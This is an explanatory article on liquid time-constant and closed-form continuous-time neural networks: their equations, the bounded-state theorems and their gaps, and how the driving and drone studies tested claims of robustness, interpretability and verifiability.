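# Safety verification of liquid time-constant and closed-form continuous-time networks

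## What are liquid time-constant and closed-form continuous-time networks?

Liquid time-constant networks (LTCs) are small recurrent neural networks, which keep an internal state and update it as inputs arrive. An ordinary recurrent network updates its state in one jump per input. In an LTC, a differential equation sets the rate at which each neuron's state changes. The networks are called "liquid" because each neuron's speed of response depends on the input and on the activity of the neurons that feed it. Closed-form continuous-time networks (CfCs), a later design largely by the same researchers, replace the differential equation with an explicit formula for the state as a function of elapsed time.

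The idea came from researchers at TU Wien, IST Austria and MIT. In *Liquid Time-constant Recurrent Neural Networks as Universal Approximators*, Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2018) modelled the network on signalling between nerve cells in small animals and showed that it can approximate any finite trajectory of a dynamical system. The equation now in general use followed in 2020 and the closed form in 2022. The name "liquid" has since been applied to much larger models. The survey *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* (2026) lists LFM2, a family of liquid-inspired models with 350 million to 8.3 billion parameters. The controllers that researchers put into cars and drones are far smaller, and the best known has 19 neurons.

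People hoped to prove things about these networks partly because they are small and partly because an LTC is a set of differential equations. Engineers also use differential equations to describe a cart, a car or a drone, so the controller and the machine it steers can be treated as one system. Mathematicians can then work out which states that system could reach.

### From a leaky neuron to the LTC equation

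The starting point is a standard model of a nerve cell that leaks charge:

dv/dt = −g·v + S

Here v is the cell's electrical potential, g is the leak conductance, and S is the sum of the currents from other cells. With no current, v decays to zero, falling to about 37 per cent of its starting value in time 1/g. This time is the cell's time constant, usually written τ.

Continuous-time recurrent networks (CT-RNNs), which Funahashi and Nakamura studied in 1993, have the same shape:

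dx/dt = −x/τ + f(x, I)

Here x is the neuron's state, I is the input, and f is a neural network, often a single layer, that depends on the input and the states of the other neurons. Training may set a different τ for each neuron, but τ is fixed afterwards. A strong input drives the neuron harder but does not change its leak rate.

Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2020), in *Liquid Time-constant Networks*, changed how the input enters. In a biological synapse the current depends on the receiving cell as well as the sending one, and they wrote it as S = f(x, I)·(A − x). The constant A is the level towards which the synapse pulls the neuron. The current shrinks as x approaches A and reverses if x goes past it. Putting this S into the leaky equation and collecting the terms in x gives the LTC equation:

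dx/dt = −x/τ + f·(A − x) = −(1/τ + f)·x + f·A

The factor in front of x is the rate of decay, and it now contains f. Its inverse is the neuron's effective time constant:

τ_sys = τ / (1 + τ·f)

If τ = 1 second, A = 1 and f is held constant at 0.1, the neuron has a time constant of 0.91 seconds and settles at 0.09. If f is 1 instead, the time constant is 0.5 seconds and the neuron settles at 0.5. So f sets both the value the neuron settles at and how quickly it gets there, whereas in a CT-RNN it sets only the value. Hasani and colleagues also prove that the time constant and the state stay within finite limits when f is a bounded, increasing function such as a sigmoid, the S-shaped curve that runs from 0 to 1.

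Accounts differ on how expressive LTCs are. In 2020 Hasani and colleagues fed a circular input through randomly weighted networks, projected the hidden activity onto its two main directions of variation, and measured the length of the resulting curve. LTCs mostly produced longer and more tangled curves than CT-RNNs or neural ODEs, which are models in which a neural network gives the rate of change directly, so the researchers claim that LTCs are more expressive. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* instead ranks LTCs between CT-RNNs and neural ODEs. That ranking seems right for what each family can represent, because a neural ODE puts no restriction on the form of the rate of change, which makes the LTC equation a special case of it. Experiments with random weights cannot change this. This relationship is also what matters for verification, since a method that handles neural ODEs in general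 also handles LTCs.

### Why an LTC needs a solver

If f is constant, the LTC equation has a textbook solution. But in a working network, f depends on the other neurons and on a sensor signal that is not known in advance, so a program called a numerical solver has to advance the state in small time steps. LTC equations are also stiff, meaning that fast and slow changes occur side by side, and Hasani and colleagues warn that the usual Runge–Kutta solvers then need an exponential number of steps. Their own "fused" solver combines two classical schemes, explicit Euler, which computes the rate of change from the present state, and implicit Euler, which computes it from the still unknown next state.

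For a time step Δt, the fused solver puts the old state into f and the new state wherever x appears linearly:

x_new = x + Δt·[−(1/τ + f)·x_new + f·A]

The unknown x_new stands on both sides, and ordinary algebra isolates it:

x_new = (x + Δt·f·A) / (1 + Δt·(1/τ + f))

When f is positive, the denominator is larger than 1, so the update multiplies the old state by a factor between 0 and 1, as it should for a leaky neuron. Explicit Euler multiplies the old state by 1 − Δt·(1/τ + f). Once Δt·(1/τ + f) exceeds 2, that factor drops below −1 and the simulated neuron swings more and more widely, although the true solution settles. The fused algorithm repeats its update several times for each input, and the amount of computation grows in proportion to the number of repeats.

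The computer in a vehicle runs the update formula with a finite Δt, and the differential equation is an idealisation of that computation. A theorem about the equation therefore applies to the program only with a bound on the difference between the two.

### The closed form

The repeated steps make LTCs slow. Hasani, Lechner and colleagues (2022), in *Closed-form continuous-time neural networks*, looked for a formula that would give the state at any later time directly, and arrived at this network:

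x(t) = σ(−f·t)·g + [1 − σ(−f·t)]·h

Here σ is the sigmoid, and f, g and h are three neural networks that share their first layers and take the previous state and the current input. The variable t is the time since the last observation, as *MTLiquid* (2026), an application to health monitoring, states explicitly. The sigmoid term is a gate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the mix of g and h. If f is positive, the gate falls towards 0 as time passes, and the state moves away from g and towards h at a speed set by f, which depends on the input. On Walker2D, a benchmark in which the network predicts the motion of a simulated walking figure, the LTC reached a mean squared error of 0.662 and took 0.78 minutes per pass through the training data. The CfC reached an error of 0.643 and took 0.08 minutes per pass.

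In the CfC formula, the gate equals one half at t = 0 whatever f is, so the network returns the average of g and h. Hasani and colleagues describe the gate as approximately 1 at t = 0, which does not match the formula as printed. The solution of a differential equation starts at the given initial state, but a CfC's output generally does not, so a CfC is not the exact solution of an LTC, even though its designers derived it from one.

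They began with a single neuron that receives a single input signal and has no connection to itself, so that f depends on the input alone. With w for 1/τ, the LTC equation for this neuron is dx/dt = −(w + f)·x + A·f. They then added a second w:

dx/dt = −(w + f)·x + A·(w + f)

The addition makes the equation solvable, because the distance between x and A now simply decays:

x(t) = (x(0) − A)·e^(−w·t − F(t)) + A

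where F(t) is the integral of f(I(s)) from time 0 to time t. There is a price, and constant inputs show it. The original neuron settles at A·f/(w + f), a level that depends on the input. The altered neuron settles at A regardless. With w = 1 and f = 0.1, that is the difference between 0.09·A and A. Hasani and colleagues concede that the extra constant "may appear to profoundly alter the dynamics" and reply that in numerical experiments its effect was marginal. The assumption has outlived their paper: *Liquid Gated Attention* (2026), which derives a newer architecture from the LTC, adopts it too.

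F(t) depends on the whole history of the input. If the input is constant over stretches of time, F(t) is an ordinary sum and the solution is exact. For arbitrary inputs, Hasani and colleagues replaced F(t) with the present value f(I(t)) times t, and multiplied the decaying term by f(−I(t)):

x̃(t) = (x(0) − A)·e^(−[w + f(I(t))]·t)·f(−I(t)) + A

This approximation x̃ is the one for which they prove an error bound. The proof assumes that the input is continuous and that f is positive, increasing, bounded (between 0 and 1 in the proof) and Lipschitz continuous, which means that its steepness never exceeds some fixed limit. Then, at every time t ≥ 0,

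|x(t) − x̃(t)| ≤ |x(0) − A|·e^(−w·t)

Both x and x̃ equal A plus (x(0) − A)·e^(−w·t) times a factor between 0 and 1. Two such factors differ by at most 1, so x and x̃ differ by at most |x(0) − A|·e^(−w·t). No smaller bound of this kind holds for all inputs, because an input that stays very low and jumps very high just before t brings the error arbitrarily close to the bound.

The bound tightens with time. With w = 1 per second, the permitted error is 97 per cent of the initial distance |x(0) − A| after one frame of a 30-frame-per-second camera, and 5 per cent after three seconds. The constant guess x̃(t) = A would satisfy the same inequality, since the exact solution approaches A at least that fast. The theorem alone is therefore no evidence that the formula follows the neuron's state as it approaches A.

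The evidence that the closed form approximates a trained LTC network is experimental. Hasani and colleagues inserted the parameters of a trained LTC driving network into the closed form and compared the output neuron in the two versions on recordings of real test drives. The mean squared error was 0.006, averaged over the recorded inputs for that one network. A safety proof requires a bound on the worst-case error, including the effect of steering on what the camera sees next.

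The final steps from x̃ to the CfC are engineering changes. The exponential drives the state to A so fast that the gradient fades during training, so the designers replaced it with a sigmoid. They also replaced the constant A with a trained network h, replaced the factor f(−I) and the initial distance with a trained network g, and added the second half of the gate. The error bound covers none of these changes, and it holds only for a single neuron under the altered equation. A safety proof for an LTC therefore doesn't directly apply to a CfC of the same size. *Continuous-Time Machine Learning* mentions later work that reformulated the exact closed form of the LTC and computes it recursively to any desired precision, but this is different from the CfC.

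### The worm's wiring and the 19-neuron controller

The equations do not specify which neuron connects to which. A neural circuit policy (NCP) is a sparse wiring of LTC or CfC neurons in four layers, loosely modelled on the nervous system of the worm *C. elegans*. Sensory neurons take in the inputs, interneurons and command neurons process them, and motor neurons give the output. Connections run mostly forward from the sensory neurons to the interneurons, form many loops among the interneurons and command neurons, and run forward again to the motor neurons. The worm's own wiring is around 90 per cent sparse, according to Analytics India Magazine's summary of the researchers' account.

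*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* (Lechner, Hasani and colleagues, 2020) presents the controller that made the design known. The controller has 19 control neurons and 253 synapses connecting 32 input features to the steering output. The closed-form paper of 2022 reports the same counts. If every control neuron received signals from all 32 features and all 19 control neurons, there would be 969 connections, so the controller has roughly a quarter of the possible connections.

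The 19 neurons are only the last stage of the system. Their input is 32 numerical features that convolutional layers, called the perception layers, extract from each camera image. MIT CSAIL's *New deep learning models require fewer neurons* also separates the two stages, describing the NCP as the part that translates the perception module's data into a steering command. A proof about the 19 neurons therefore covers how they respond to the 32 features, but doesn't establish which values those features can take for camera images of a road.

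### A cart, a pole and the vocabulary of verification

In a standard test problem in control, a pole stands on a hinge on top of a cart, and a controller pushes the cart left or right to keep the pole upright. The cart and pole are the plant, the physical system under control. Four numbers describe the plant's state: the cart's position and speed, and the pole's angle and turning speed. The controller reads these numbers and returns a force, which moves the cart and changes what the controller reads next. The plant and controller together form the closed loop. A liquid controller also has its own state, so an analysis of a loop with 19 LTC neurons must track 4 + 19 = 23 numbers.

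If the cart can start anywhere within five centimetres of the centre and the pole anywhere within one degree of upright, there are infinitely many possible starting states, and simulation can try only some of them. The reachable set at a given time is every state the closed loop can be in at that time from those starts. Nobody can compute this set exactly for most nonlinear systems, so verification tools compute a simpler shape that encloses it, such as a box or an ellipsoid. A sequence of these shapes over time is called a reachtube.

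The unsafe set contains the states that the safety requirement forbids, such as a pole leaning by more than 12 degrees or a cart beyond the end of its track. If the reachtube contains the reachable sets and never touches the unsafe set, the loop is safe from all of those starts until the tube ends. If the tube does touch the unsafe set, the result is inconclusive. The pole might be able to fall, or the shapes might be larger than necessary. This excess tends to build up when a tool computes each shape from the one before. A forward invariant set, which the system never leaves once inside, removes the time limit. If such a set contains all the starts and no unsafe state, the loop stays safe indefinitely.

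Reachtubes also differ in the strength of their guarantees. With a sound guarantee, the tube is mathematically certain to contain every behaviour of the model, so the calculation has to allow for solver errors and the computer's rounding. With a statistical guarantee, a tool typically simulates a sample of starting states and builds a tube that contains the model's behaviour with a stated confidence, say 99 per cent, under stated assumptions, such as how the sample was drawn. The 99 per cent describes the procedure, which may return a tube that misses some behaviour about once in a hundred uses, and not the chance that the pole stays up on a particular run. Both guarantees cover only the model, so a real cart can leave the tube if it has friction that the equations leave out.

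## What has been claimed for these networks in driving and drone flight, and how was it tested?

The researchers who designed liquid networks promoted them as controllers for vehicles that steer by camera. Their publications and other accounts of the work repeatedly claim that the networks are compact, interpretable, robust and verifiable. Each claim needs different evidence. Anyone can check compactness by counting parameters. Interpretability depends on whether a person can follow how the network arrives at its output, and robustness on how well it performs when conditions change. A controller is verifiable if someone can prove that the closed loop stays out of the unsafe set.

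### The claims in the researchers' words

In *Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*, Lechner, Hasani and colleagues claim "superior generalizability, interpretability and robustness" over much larger networks. In the accompanying press statement, IST Austria's *New Deep Learning Models* (2020), Lechner said that the whole system has only 75,000 trainable parameters, a reduction of two orders of magnitude, and that most of them are in the perception layers. Yuan (2020), writing for the technology site Synced, reported that the complete system is 63 times smaller than the best convolutional network and that its control part is 970 times sparser than that of an LSTM. An LSTM (long short-term memory network) is a widely used recurrent network that updates a memory cell once per input, using trained gates that control what is stored and erased.

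The ratio of 970 seems about ten times too large for the LSTM the researchers describe, unless they counted something else. Their plots show 64 LSTM cells. If those cells received the same 32 features as the NCP, an ordinary LSTM layer would have 4 × 64 × (64 + 32) = 24,576 weights, which is 97 times the NCP's 253 synapses.

Hasani said in the same statement that "the role of every single cell at any driving decision can be identified". Lechner said that noise in the images was "an insurmountable problem" for the other networks but that the NCP resisted it, which he attributed to the neuron model and the architecture.

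Neither man claimed in that statement that anyone had formally verified the controller. The closest word is "auditable" in the paper's title. In his doctoral thesis, *Interpretable Recurrent Neural Networks in Continuous-time Control Environments*, Hasani (2020) uses auditability and interpretability interchangeably and writes that "there is no formal and mathematical definition for interpretability". He considers one model more interpretable than another if people can understand its inner workings and decisions more easily. He also counts robustness, fairness and trust among the properties that an interpretable model should have. An "auditable" controller in this sense is one that people can inspect, which is weaker than having a safety proof.

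The case for verifiability comes from a parallel line of work by some of the same people. Lechner, one of the lead researchers on the driving controller, wrote a thesis on verification, *Learning Verifiable Representations* (2022). It deals with quantized networks, which compute with reduced numerical precision, and Bayesian networks, whose weights are probability distributions, and does not verify the driving controller. The thesis lists two papers on verifying continuous-time networks that he wrote with Hasani and others, *On the Verification of Neural ODEs with Stochastic Guarantees* and *GoTube*. Lechner places the NCP, LTC and GoTube papers among "loosely connected works" that are not part of the thesis.

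### Keeping a car in its lane

For the driving study, the team collected many hours of video of people driving around Boston, along with the steering at each moment. They trained the perception layers and the 19-neuron controller together to reproduce the human steering. They compared this network with an LSTM, a CT-RNN and a memoryless convolutional network adapted from an earlier end-to-end driving system.

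*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy* reports two kinds of test. In the passive test, each network received recorded images, and the researchers compared its steering with the human driver's. In the active test, the network steered a real car, so its output affected the next camera images. The LSTM did best in the passive test but failed to drive properly in the active test once the researchers disturbed the images. In the active test, a small steering error puts the car somewhere the human driver never was, where the next image may be unlike anything in the training data, and errors can compound. Accuracy on recordings is therefore weak evidence of how well a network drives, whether it is a liquid network or an LSTM.

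The disturbance was artificial noise in the camera images. The team published videos of all four networks without noise and at noise variances of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3. IST Austria does not report crash counts or the number of runs for this comparison. Resistance to pixel noise does not guarantee resistance to other changes in conditions, such as low sun, snow or a worn lane marking. The team chose the training settings by trial on the passive data and did not search them exhaustively because that would have taken too much computation, so the gap might have been smaller if the competing networks had been better tuned.

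### Flying a drone to a red chair

The most detailed numbers come from a drone study, *Robust flight navigation out of distribution with liquid neural networks* (Chahine, Hasani and colleagues, 2023), which trained networks to fly a four-rotor drone towards an object in its camera view. A human pilot flew the training runs in a wood. The researchers enlarged this data set more than 2.5 times with synthetic sequences, made by cropping a single photograph more and more tightly so that the target seemed to get closer. Each network turned camera images into velocity commands, which the drone's built-in flight controller converted into rotor speeds.

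In the main test, the drone started about 10 metres from a red camping chair. A flight succeeded if the drone came within 2 metres of the chair and kept it in the centre of the picture for 10 seconds. It failed if the drone lost sight of the chair and could not recover, or had not reached it after 30 seconds. The drone flew 40 times under each network's control in each of four places: the training wood, another part of that wood, a lawn among buildings on the MIT campus, and a brick patio with other chairs, some of them red.

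The tests compared the liquid networks with the LSTM, with GRU-ODE and ODE-RNN, which both combine a recurrent network with a neural ODE, and with a temporal convolutional network (TCN), which applies filters along the sequence of images. The table gives the number of successful flights out of 40. "NCP" means an NCP built from LTC neurons, and "CfC" means an NCP built from CfC neurons.

| Network | Training wood | Other part of wood | Campus lawn | Brick patio |
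|---|---|---|---|---|
| CfC | 34 | 38 | 36 | 27 |
| NCP | 40 | 38 | 23 | 21 |
| LSTM | 33 | 37 | 25 | 11 |
| ODE-RNN | 25 | 33 | 7 | 10 |
| GRU-ODE | 20 | 7 | 13 | 7 |
| TCN | 3 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Chahine and colleagues write that both liquid variants outperformed the other models, and that robustness at this level "is exclusive to liquid networks". The table supports this for the CfC in the two unfamiliar places, where it beat the LSTM by 11 flights out of 40 on the lawn and by 16 on the patio. Gaps that wide are unlikely to be due to chance. The table does not support the claim for the NCP, which succeeded in 23 flights on the lawn, compared with 25 for the LSTM. In the wood, the CfC beat the LSTM by only one flight in each location.

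The researchers tuned the settings for each architecture and flew the model with the lowest loss. The 40 flights therefore show how reliable that one trained model was, but not how often training a CfC or an LSTM from scratch would produce a model as good, which a comparison of architectures needs.

Further tests in the same study varied the task:

- **Distance.** From 20 metres, twice the training distance, the CfC reached the chair in 9 of 10 flights, the NCP in 5, the ODE-RNN in 1 and the other networks in none. From 30 metres, the CfC managed 2 and the NCP 1. The results at 10 metres include a success rate of 5 per cent for the TCN, which is impossible with 10 flights, so at least one entry is wrong.
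- **A changed target.** With the chair turned on its side or upside down, the CfC still succeeded in more than 80 per cent of flights on the lawn, and the LSTM's success rate halved. When a black curtain hid half of the chair, the CfC's rate dropped to around 60 per cent, while the NCP and the ODE-RNN held theirs.
- **Altered images.** The researchers changed the noise, brightness, contrast and colour saturation of recorded flights and computed how far each network's commands would have carried the drone off its original path. The CfC deviated least in all four cases. The NCP was sensitive to saturation. The recorded images stayed the same whatever the network commanded, so this was a passive test.
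- **Several targets in a row.** The CfC completed 14 of 20 flights past three chairs, against 30 per cent for the LSTM. A hand-written program helped, by taking over from the network whenever the drone had come close enough to a chair and lifting the drone 1.6 metres so that it could look for the next one.
- **A moving target.** The CfC followed a chair through 8.8 positions on average and the LSTM through 5.8, counting only the flights in which the network had picked up the target at all.

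These numbers measure whether the drone completed its task. A flight failed if the chair disappeared from view or time ran out, so the success rates cannot be converted into crash rates. The study also defines no unsafe set. Test flights have limited power to rule out rare failures. The NCP's 40 successes in the training wood are the best result in the table, but a network that failed 7 per cent of the time would have about one chance in 18 of succeeding 40 times in a row. To show with 95 per cent confidence that a controller fails less than once in 10,000 flights, the team would need roughly 30,000 flights without a failure, all under the conditions the claim covers.

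The public statement was more general than the data. *Drones navigate unseen environments with liquid neural networks*, from MIT's electrical engineering and computer science department, praised the networks' "prowess in making reliable decisions in unknown domains", but the best of them failed in about one in three flights on the patio.

In later work from the same group, *Gaussian Splatting to Real World Flight Navigation Transfer with Liquid Networks* (2024), Quach, Chahine and colleagues trained networks without any real flights, using a photorealistic simulation of an indoor scene, and then flew them outdoors on a real drone. Their CfC controllers had 34 liquid neurons, and the LSTM they used for comparison was about 25 times larger. They report that the skills carried over to flights past several targets, although training had covered only single targets. These results are further evidence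 of robustness from the original team's own testing.

### The claim that liquid networks learn causes

Chahine and colleagues attribute the drone results to liquid networks' ability to capture the cause and effect in a task. On this account, a network that has learned "steer towards the chair" should do well on a patio, while one that has learned "steer towards the red patch in front of the trees" should not. For the theory, they rely on a theorem in *Causal Navigation by Continuous-time Neural Networks* (Vorbach, Hasani and colleagues, 2021), which also tested liquid networks on simulated drones. As they summarise the theorem, an LTC network is a dynamic causal model if f is increasing, bounded and Lipschitz continuous. A dynamic causal model is a set of equations with separate terms for how parts of the system influence one another and how outside interventions affect it.

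This proof concerns the form of the LTC equation. Its conditions depend only on f, so they hold for any LTC, even a badly trained one that always steers left. Whether a particular network has learned the right cause for its steering has to be tested, and the evidence comes from the flights on the lawn and the patio. On the lawn, the NCP, to which the theorem applies directly, did slightly worse than the LSTM, while the CfC, which follows a different formula, did much better. The theorem does not seem to explain that pattern.

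### What the interpretability evidence consists of

The researchers offer attention maps, recordings of single neurons, and decision trees fitted to neurons as evidence that people can understand these controllers.

An attention map, or saliency map, shows which parts of the camera image most affected the network. Both vehicle studies used VisualBackProp, which averages the activity of each convolutional layer into one coarse image. It enlarges the last layer's image to the size of the one before, multiplies the two, and repeats this back to the first layer. The result is bright where all the layers responded strongly. For the car, Hasani reported that the maps highlighted the kerbside and the horizon. For the drone, the liquid networks' maps highlighted the chair more clearly and from earlier in the flight than the other networks' maps did.

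The calculation uses only the convolutional layers. The liquid neurons influence the map indirectly, because the two parts train together, but the map doesn't show what the liquid neurons do with the features they receive. Chahine and colleagues report that in some flights the LSTM's perception layers located the chair correctly but the drone still flew away from it, so an engineer who looked only at the map would have expected those flights to succeed.

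Recordings of single neurons give more direct evidence about the controller. In the driving study, the team plotted the activity of 13 NCP neurons and 64 LSTM cells against the steering angle, and used colour to show how each NCP neuron's output and time constant varied along the road. An advantage of a small network is that a person can look at every plot and notice, for example, that one neuron is active mainly in left-hand bends. But the plots cover only the situations in which the researchers recorded the neurons, and a neuron that behaves predictably on dry roads in daylight may do something else at a junction the car never visited.

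Decision trees turn such observations into rules. Wang, Xiao and colleagues at MIT, including Hasani and Rus, developed the method in *Interpreting Neural Policies with Disentangled Tree Representations* (2022), published as *Measuring Interpretability of Neural Policies of Robots with Disentangled Representation*. For one task, lane following in VISTA, a simulator built from real driving data, they trained compact networks on about 200,000 pairs of images and control commands. They then fitted a tree of yes-or-no questions about the car's heading error and distance from the lane centre to each neuron's activity. Each path through the tree is a readable rule, such as "the car is to the right of the centre and pointing right". One neuron provided finer control when the car was to the right of the lane centre.

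A tree of this kind approximates the neuron and is fitted to the cases in the sample. The evaluation in VISTA comprised 100 episodes of 100 frames each, about 17 minutes of driving. A tree that matched its neuron on 99 per cent of those 10,000 frames would be wrong on 100 of them, and those could be the frames in which the car was about to leave the road. Even if every tree matched its neuron on every frame, that would not show how the network behaves in situations outside the sample.

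Safety is also a property of the whole loop over time. An engineer could know the role of all 19 neurons and see nothing alarming, yet the car might still swing further from the lane centre at each correction because its steering responds with a delay that none of the plots include. Conversely, a network with scattered attention maps and unreadable neurons may never leave its lane. Inspection alone therefore does not settle whether the system is safe. For that, an analyst needs either a concrete run that ends in the unsafe set or a reachtube that stays clear of it. Inspection can still suggest where to look for such a run.

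### Results from 2025 and 2026

Recent work outside the original team gives mixed support, and none of the studies below repeats the lane-keeping or drone experiments.

*Neuronal Attention Circuit (NAC) for Representation Learning* (2025) comes closest to driving. It introduces a new attention-based layer and compares it with rival designs in two driving simulators. In OpenAI's CarRacing, where the models chose a steering action from a fixed set, all of them were right about 80 per cent of the time. The three best scores were 80.72, 80.62 and 80.61 per cent, all from versions of the new layer. Such small differences suggest that the choice of layer hardly matters on an easy steering task. The score also measures agreement with the correct action, much like the passive test of the car, in which the LSTM came first.

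In *Comparative Analysis of Liquid Neural Networks and LSTM for Sequential Pattern Recognition*, Thu, Oo and Supnithi (2026) compared CfCs with LSTMs on digits recorded by a motion-sensitive camera, sketches, handwriting and the early detection of sepsis in hospital patients. They found that CfCs made better use of their parameters and coped better with missing data when timing was a natural part of the data, as in the hospital records. They suggest that liquid networks are better suited to autonomous navigation, among other critical uses, but none of their four tasks involved navigation.

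*LNN-Fly* (2026) describes a newer liquid-style controller that steers a drone around obstacles. It has a 32-number hidden state whose time constant depends on the input and on the time since the last update. The design is meant to keep the controller working when images and commands arrive at irregular intervals. Its update formula differs from both the LTC equation and the CfC, so any proof about those older networks would need reworking before it applied to this one.

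### Liquid AI's language models

Hasani, Lechner, Amini and Rus later founded a company, Liquid AI, which released a family of language models called LFM2 in 2025. The tests on cars and drones, and any theorem about LTC or CfC neurons, have no direct bearing on these models, although the company's name may lead people to credit its products with the properties claimed for the 19-neuron controller. By the company's own description, LFM2 consists of gated short convolutions, which combine each piece of text with a few preceding ones, and attention layers, which can draw on all the preceding text. The models contain no LTC or CfC neurons, and even the smallest, with 350 million parameters, is more than 4,000 times the size of the complete driving system.

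### Claims and evidence

| Claim | Evidence offered | Test or proof? |
|---|---|---|
| Compact | 19 control neurons, 253 synapses and 75,000 parameters in the complete driving system (IST Austria) | Neither: a count that anyone can check |
| Interpretable | Attention maps (Chahine and colleagues), plots of single neurons (*Neural circuit policies enabling auditable autonomy*), decision trees (Wang and colleagues) | Test, on sampled situations |
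| Robust | Driving with noisy images; 40 drone flights per network in each of four places, plus smaller tests (Chahine and colleagues) | Test |
| Causal, as an explanation of robustness | Theorem on the form of the LTC equation (Vorbach and colleagues) | Proof about the equation, whatever the network has learned |
| Verifiable | Separate papers on verifying continuous-time networks, which Lechner lists; no safety proof in the car or drone study | Neither, for the car and the drone |

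## What do the equations guarantee by themselves?

The car and drone studies contain no safety proof, but Hasani and colleagues proved limits on a neuron's time constant and state in the paper that introduced the LTC equation. The two theorems hold for a whole class of networks, regardless of the training data. They call the limit on the state "state stability" and write that the outputs of LTCs "never explode even if their inputs grow to infinity".

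### Limits on the time constant and the state

Suppose that each connection into a neuron contributes a positive weight times a sigmoid, and let W be the sum of those weights. Then f always lies between 0 and W. Putting these two extremes into the formula τ_sys = τ/(1 + τ·f) gives the theorem about the time constant:

τ/(1 + τ·W) ≤ τ_sys ≤ τ

With τ = 1 second and W = 9, the neuron's time constant stays between 0.1 and 1 second for any sensor signal. The lower limit helps an analyst choose time steps short enough to follow the neuron's fastest changes.

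The theorem about the state is

min(0, A_min) ≤ x(t) ≤ max(0, A_max)

where A_min and A_max are the smallest and largest of the constants A belonging to the neuron's connections. If they all share one positive A, the state stays between 0 and A.

The sign of dx/dt is enough to prove this. Written as

dx/dt = −x/τ + f·(A − x)

the LTC equation has a leak that pulls the state towards 0 and a synaptic term that pulls it towards A. At x = A the synaptic term vanishes and dx/dt = −A/τ, so the state moves down. At x = 0 the leak vanishes and dx/dt = f·A, so the state moves up, or stands still if f is zero. The standing-still case needs a little more care. Below 0 both terms are positive or zero and the leak is strictly positive, so the state can only rise there. Above A the state can only fall. To get outside the interval, the state would have to move away from it at a point where it can only move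 back. So a state that starts between 0 and A never leaves.

The argument uses only the fact that f is never negative. The sensor signal and the other neurons affect x only through f, so the argument holds whatever values they take. It therefore applies to every neuron at once, and the state of a 19-neuron network stays in a 19-dimensional box. For the network taken alone, that box is a forward invariant set. Hasani and colleagues state the theorem for a finite period, but the sign argument has no time limit.

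The paper's own proof instead sets x to its upper limit, M = max(0, A_max), and finds that dx/dt is negative or zero there. It then replaces dx/dt with (x(t + Δt) − x(t))/Δt, which amounts to one explicit Euler step, and concludes that x(t + Δt) ≤ M. This covers only a step that starts at the limit, and explicit Euler steps from inside the interval can leave it. With τ = 1, A = 2, f = 0.5 and x = 1, the rate of change is −0.5, so a step of 4 seconds lands at −1, below the lower limit of 0. The theorem is true of the differential equation, but the Euler step does not prove it. The proof of the lower limit also has an inequality printed the wrong way round, although its conclusion is correct.

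The printed theorem omits the condition that the state starts inside the interval. A neuron with A = 2 and a starting state of 5 violates the bound at time zero. Recurrent networks usually start with every state at 0, which is always inside the interval. A state that starts above A falls at least as fast as e^(−t/τ) until it reaches A.

A lemma in the paper's appendix does include the starting state, and for a positive A it gives a lower ceiling. When f is at its maximum W, the neuron settles at τ·A·W/(1 + τ·W), and a state that starts below this level never rises above it. With τ = 1, W = 1 and A = 2, the ceiling is 1 instead of 2. The lemma's lower limit, the smaller of that level and the starting value, is wrong because the state decays towards 0 when f is zero.

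### Why the limit survives the solver

The limit on the state also needs a proof for the update that the vehicle's computer runs. For the fused solver the proof is short. Its formula can be written with the three terms spelled out:

x_new = (1·x + Δt·f·A + (Δt/τ)·0) / (1 + Δt·f + Δt/τ)

The numerator multiplies x, A and 0 by 1, Δt·f and Δt/τ respectively, and the denominator is the sum of those multipliers. If f is not negative, x_new is therefore a weighted average of x, A and 0. An average cannot lie outside the range of the values averaged, so a state between 0 and A stays there for any step size and any number of repeats.

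With τ = 1, A = 2, Δt = 0.5, x = 1 and f = 0.5, x_new is 1.5/1.75 = 0.857. This is a weighted average, with weights of 0.571 on x, 0.143 on A and 0.286 on 0. Even with a step of 100 seconds, the result is 0.669, which is still inside the interval from 0 to 2 and close to 0.667, where the neuron settles.

The solver can stay within the theorem's limit and still be inaccurate. If f stays at 0.5, the exact solution after half a second is 0.824, so the fused step is off by 0.033.

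### If f can be negative

Hasani and colleagues assume in the proofs that f is positive, but in describing the solver they allow any activation function and give tanh as their example. The tanh function runs from −1 to 1. Take a neuron with no connection to itself, τ = 2 and A = 1, and a constant input that holds f at −0.9. Then

dx/dt = −(0.5 − 0.9)·x − 0.9 = 0.4·x − 0.9

The leak term now drives the state away from equilibrium exponentially, with a time constant of −2.5 seconds. From x = 0 the solution is x(t) = 2.25·(1 − e^(0.4·t)), which falls below −120 within ten seconds, although the theorem would keep it between 0 and 1. The fused solver does not prevent this, because the weight on A is now negative and the update is no longer an average. With Δt = 0.5, the solver multiplies the old state by 1.25 at every step.

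The state can grow exponentially only if f falls below −1/τ, which tanh can do only if τ is greater than 1. With τ at or below 1, the state stays finite but can still leave the theorem's interval. For example, with τ = 1 and f held at −0.9, the neuron settles at −9·A.

The same paper contains networks of this kind. To compare expressivity, Hasani and colleagues ran LTCs with sigmoid, tanh, hard tanh (a version of tanh made of straight lines) and ReLU, which replaces negative numbers with zero. The theorem about the state covers the sigmoid and ReLU networks, but ReLU has no upper limit, so W does not exist for the ReLU networks and their time constants can shrink towards zero.

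The designers' published code keeps each neuron's state within a fixed interval, with one exception. *Source code for ncps.torch.ltc_cell* (Lechner and Hasani, 2022) computes f as a sum of weights times sigmoids. By default, each update divides the time since the last input into six fused steps, and each step sets the new state to a weighted average of the old state, the neuron's resting level and one target level per connection. The resting level replaces 0, so the interval runs from the smallest to the largest of the resting and target levels instead of from 0 to A. (A tiny constant added to the denominator to prevent division by zero also gives 0 a negligible weight.) The network then scales and shifts the motor neurons' states, so its output also has a fixed range.

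The exception is that training can make the weights negative. The code can prevent this by passing every weight through softplus, a smooth function whose output is always positive, or by clipping negative weights to zero, which happens only when the user calls the clipping function. A single LTC cell uses clipping by default, so a user who forgets the call can train a network with negative weights, to which the theorem does not apply. The complete LTC layer in the same library (Lechner and Hasani, 2022, *Source code for ncps.torch.ltc*) uses softplus by default. Anyone relying on the theorem for a trained network should check the signs of its weights, which takes one line of code.

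### The same limit for a CfC

A similar limit is even easier to prove for a CfC. Its gate, which mixes the outputs of g and h, lies between 0 and 1 for any elapsed time and any value of f, positive or negative, so the state always lies between those two outputs. If the outputs of g and h stay between −1 and 1, so does the state. A single update brings any starting state into this interval, because the formula uses the previous state only as an input to f, g and h.

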